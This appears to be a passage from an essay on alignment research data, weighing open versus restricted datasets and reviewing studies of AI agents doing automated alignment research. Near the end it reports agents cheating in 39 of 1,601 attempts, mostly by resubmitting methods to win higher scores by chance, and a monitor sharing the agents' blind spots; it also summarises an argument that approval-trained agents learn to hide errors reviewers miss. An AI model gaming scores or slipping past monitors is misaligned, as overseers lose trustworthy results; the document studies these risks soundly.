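The strongest argument for open release is that outsiders can find mistakes without the steward's permission. A steward has little reason to approve a study that might embarrass it. Because Anthropic published its comparisons, Yeh and colleagues could relabel some of them and show how often the new labels differed from the original choice. Open data also gives a student the same access as a large company, and copies survive if the steward closes. With restricted access, somebody has to choose the users, and even a policy open to all can favour the largest companies, as Chatbot Arena's did.

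The best argument for restricting access is that a steward can open a closed dataset later but can't retrieve one that thousands of people have downloaded. If a participant withdraws, or someone discovers a dangerous method in a transcript, the steward has a chance of getting the copies deleted when only a short list of approved users has them. Restriction also keeps test questions out of training data, and people may speak more freely if they know who will have access to what they say.

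Restricting access makes most sense where a mistaken release would do serious and permanent harm, as with recordings of meetings, lists of working attacks and current test questions. Preference data is usually safe to publish if the participants agreed and the steward has removed personal details. Keeping it closed would mostly protect the steward from criticism and its favoured users from competition.

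Some reasons for secrecy also expire. Developers fix weaknesses, researchers publish their methods and old test questions go out of use. A steward could record why each dataset is restricted, set a review date, perhaps a year ahead, and release the data if the reason no longer applies. Crystallographers accepted a similar delay before the release of their structures. If a dataset is restricted to protect a participant's privacy, the steward would also need the participant's permission to release it.

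## Are records of human researchers still worth collecting now that AI systems do alignment research?

Rules for protecting recordings matter only if the recordings are useful. When Biddulph proposed collecting them in January 2023, he expected AI systems to learn alignment research largely by imitating human researchers. By August 2026, AI agents were doing some of that research without such recordings. The agents have done well where a computer can score the result, so the argument for recording people now depends mostly on work that can't be scored this way.

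### The bet in 2023

Besides betting on imitation, Biddulph hoped the records would give alignment an advantage over other AI research. Once AI could speed up science, companies might use it mainly to build more powerful models. An advantage in data could help offset that, and the advantage would grow with the amount collected. He expected the plan to appeal most to people who thought powerful AI was many years away, because they would have longer to collect data.

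Biddulph also said the records would matter less if developers used reinforcement learning. A model trained this way needs far less data from researchers at the start, because it learns from the scores its own attempts receive. He still preferred imitation, but if developers had to use scores, he suggested training on the recordings first and using human feedback only for the final part of training.

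Training on scores has improved models a lot. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes rapid progress on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

### Automated alignment researchers

Some alignment problems can also be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten of them, including deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Kirchner had previously led the work on the 2022 research corpus.

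For each failure, four "librarian" agents first wrote a shared survey of published methods. Five research agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey, proposed a way to retrain a small model, and wrote up the method before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one AI chip, and a separate program scored the retrained model. The agents' results and code went to a shared forum and leaderboard, where the other agents could build on them.

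The score shows how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes on each test:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that starts at 40% and reaches 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

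The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents needed little new human data, since 74% of their methods trained the model partly on its own answers.

#### The comparison with researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the study's rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher, five agents cost about $128 in model fees for 6.4 hours, while one researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours.

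The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could revise their methods, and their result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of two points, the one with the highest score would still look about five points better than it was.

A second experiment bears more directly on Biddulph's bet. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. But the agents received only finished ideas, without any record of how the researchers had reached them, and all the agents could already read the human literature.

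That literature may have mattered more. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. In another comparison, removing the forum lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be chance. If they are real, they are a reason to provide a good research corpus and quick sharing of results, both of which are much easier to arrange than recordings of people at work.

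#### What the agents were not asked to do

People chose the ten failures and the tests before the agents began. An agent can't improve its score on a failure that nobody has noticed, and Chen and colleagues list unknown failures as a weakness of the approach. They also didn't check whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for around 60 hours of work, but the audit covered only the failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

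### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers also need to judge which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight problems from AI development, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent ran it and reported back, so the model's own programming ability mattered less. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who used the same coding agent but had to design and interpret their experiments without AI help.

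Each attempt could use 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best expert attempt at each problem and compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40 hours. The estimate is rough because it is based on only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

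Models don't seem to need recordings of people to get this good at experiments with a clear score. They do worse when the score isn't clear. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the scoring method. The study also didn't cover choosing which problem to work on.

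The strongest experts began by measuring how much the results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. The final scores didn't show this difference, but Jaffe and Sherburn could see it in the transcripts of how both worked. A developer might be able to correct the model's habit with one sentence of instructions, though, in which case a few well-chosen records would do as much good as a large archive.

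These results also weaken the claim that recordings would give alignment an advantage. Chen and colleagues used a general-purpose model, not one trained for alignment research. A recording of someone designing a good training experiment would help a company make models more capable as well as safer. An advantage for alignment is more plausible in work that other AI researchers rarely do, such as judging whether the evidence shows a model is safe to release.

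### Research that is hard to score

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Work that improves a number is the easiest to check. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and mathematics expose many of its mistakes. People can check what he calls conceptual research only by thinking about its arguments and debating them. Alignment includes a good deal of this, such as working out how a future model might deceive its developers before any model can. Carlsmith thinks AI is more likely to automate empirical alignment research first, which would then help with the conceptual part.

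Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that automated research could persuade people to release a dangerous model even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people make consistent errors in judging them. Training an agent to win people's approval on such tasks teaches it to avoid the mistakes that people notice.

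Suppose reviewers catch 90% of statistical errors but only 10% of unjustified assumptions. Training an AI system on their verdicts will remove most of the statistical errors from its reports but leave most of the unjustified assumptions. The same reviewers will then have less reason to doubt the reports.

Combining the results of many studies can also mislead if the studies share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, but if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect hidden connections like this to be more common among agents' studies than people's, because the agents have the same training and underlying model.

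Their argument gives some support to Biddulph's preference for imitation. A model trained to copy researchers is under less pressure to find whatever its reviewers will approve, and its mistakes may be more familiar to reviewers. But it would also copy the researchers' blind spots, and collecting more records would not remove them.

Carlsmith considers a version of the same idea, in which a model learns to work like a particular top researcher, so that people might trust it even on questions where they couldn't check its answers. He calls it a "very open question" whether this would work, because any one person has written so little and nobody can train a model directly on that person's thoughts. Process data, especially with running commentary, would ease both problems.

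### Recording expert judgement

A smaller project is to record how experts judge each other's arguments. Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, AI safety, politics and other subjects. Experts rated each critique on qualities such as whether it was correct, clear and aimed at a central part of the argument, which they could do without agreeing on the answer to the underlying question.

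In one example, somebody claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The better objection is that anyone who calls all of her beliefs true has already accepted her moral views.

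Longer reasoning made little difference to how well models ranked the critiques. Cooper and colleagues suspect that models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to arguments like these. If so, models could learn something from expert ratings that they don't learn from other training. Like Biddulph, Cooper and colleagues want to improve skills that make AI safer without making it much more capable in general.

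The ratings are slow to produce and come from few people. At 5–15 minutes per short critique, the 1,458 ratings would have taken about 120 to 365 hours. Emery Cooper supplied 946 of them, so a model trained on these ratings might learn Cooper's judgement, which is fine only if that judgement is good.

#### Judging research proposals

For *TASTE*, a separate project from TasteVal, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

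Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement afterwards was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. But when researchers said they were strongly confident after a discussion, others agreed with them 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

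An archive that recorded which proposal each expert preferred, but not how sure the expert was, would therefore have collected mostly noise. Good judgements also take time. Going by the study's schedule, the researchers spent about 90 hours in total, or roughly an hour per usable pair, which is far longer than crowdworkers need to compare two chatbot answers.

Baig and colleagues also recorded and transcribed the discussions, so alignment researchers sometimes agree to recording when they are paid and know its purpose. The transcripts show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Anyone using the scores for training would want to treat these cases differently, because a different expectation, unlike a misreading, may not be a mistake.

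The best model, Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, and most other models did no better than chance. So on this task, unlike in TasteVal, models still had something to learn from people.

### Do the records teach models anything?

Baig and colleagues came closest to testing this by putting examples of researchers' preferences in the models' instructions. Adding examples to the scoring guide raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 48% to 54% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Their explanations suggest that the models often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. However, a few examples in a prompt are a weak substitute for training on thousands.

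Other tests use research records to evaluate models rather than train them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from experts' and models' attempts and asked models to predict each score from the experiment's description and the earlier results. Models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and making the best prediction that random variation allows. Finished papers couldn't support this kind of test because they leave out most of the experiments done along the way.

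*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) describes a test that uses finished papers. Models saw the main claim of an alignment paper and had up to 64 guesses at the other experiments in it. Together, the models identified all eight hidden findings of one paper but only two of seven in another. The test covered four papers, which is too few to rank the models. A model can also suggest a good experiment that the researchers did not run, or ran but left out of the paper. A record of their work would help to distinguish these cases.

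A personal blog post, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, relays a result from Anthropic that is closer to what Biddulph had in mind. Anthropic reportedly took real research sessions and compared the researcher's next step with one proposed by a model. Judges preferred the proposal from Opus 4.7 in 50% of cases and the one from Claude Mythos in 60%. This second-hand account leaves out how Anthropic chose the sessions, which matters because sessions in which the researcher took a wrong turn would make the model look better.

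None of these studies compared a model trained on alignment researchers' process data with one trained without it. Such a comparison would test Biddulph's bet directly, but perhaps nobody has published one. A developer could train one copy of a model on alignment papers and another on the same papers plus the records behind them, then ask both to judge new proposals.

The test would need more data than Baig and colleagues have. With 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in score from 60% to 70%, a study would need about 350 pairs for each model, or fewer if both models judged the same pairs. At an hour per pair, 350 pairs would take about 350 hours of expert time. A central organisation could probably arrange this more easily than any single team.

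Bowkis and colleagues suggest another test, which would use the logs of completed projects, including drafts, meeting notes and code. An agent would receive the records up to some point and continue the project, and people could compare its work with what the researchers did next. Even a few dozen projects would be valuable for this. The steward would have to keep the records out of models' training data, since a model that had already seen how a project turned out would appear much more capable than it was.

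Older records may be especially useful because researchers now do much of their work with AI agents, so a new recording often mixes human and machine judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn had to pay experts to design experiments without AI help. Document histories from before 2023 contain little AI-assisted work, and many researchers still have them.

### When agents produce the records

Researchers don't have to persuade AI agents to record their work, and agents' records can be more complete than the notes most human researchers keep. Chen and colleagues' system kept a written method for each of 1,601 attempts, including the kind of failures that volunteers tend to discard. Each agent had to finalise its description before seeing the result, so it couldn't invent a better reason afterwards.

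Whoever runs the AI agents holds the records of their research in one place from the start. A central organisation would no longer need hundreds of people to contribute records individually, but it would need a few companies to give outsiders access to theirs.

Outsiders have good reason to ask for the full logs. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code before each run and confirmed the suspected cheating afterwards. If it has a blind spot, all three stages may share it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of hidden connection. If the monitor missed half of the cheating, the true rate would be 4.9%. Someone with the full logs could use a different model to look for the missing cases.

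Outsiders can make some of these records themselves. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks. Running five agents for 48 hours on each of the ten failures would cost about

$$5 \times 48 \times 10 \times \$4 = \$9{,}600$$

in model fees, plus the cost of the chips. An independent organisation could afford this and publish every log, without asking anyone to reveal a private conversation. It couldn't repeat Sonnet 5's work on the early version of Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic has that model. The records that outsiders can't recreate therefore come from work on unreleased models, where a mistaken safety judgement could do the most harm.

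Companies and researchers already restrict access to material like this. Baig and colleagues share their benchmark and the underlying feedback with AI safety researchers on request. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) do the same with the main set of rated arguments from *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Jaffe and Sherburn don't release their tasks at all, to keep them out of training data. Logs from inside a company would need even tighter rules, because they may contain ways to make models more capable.

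Even complete agent logs would omit the decisions people make in meetings and in comments on documents. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the early stages of automation, people will still choose the targets, judge how far a result applies and decide whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. There is less to record here than in the hours Biddulph hoped to capture, and a company could have staff write down what they decided, how confident they were and what would change their minds.
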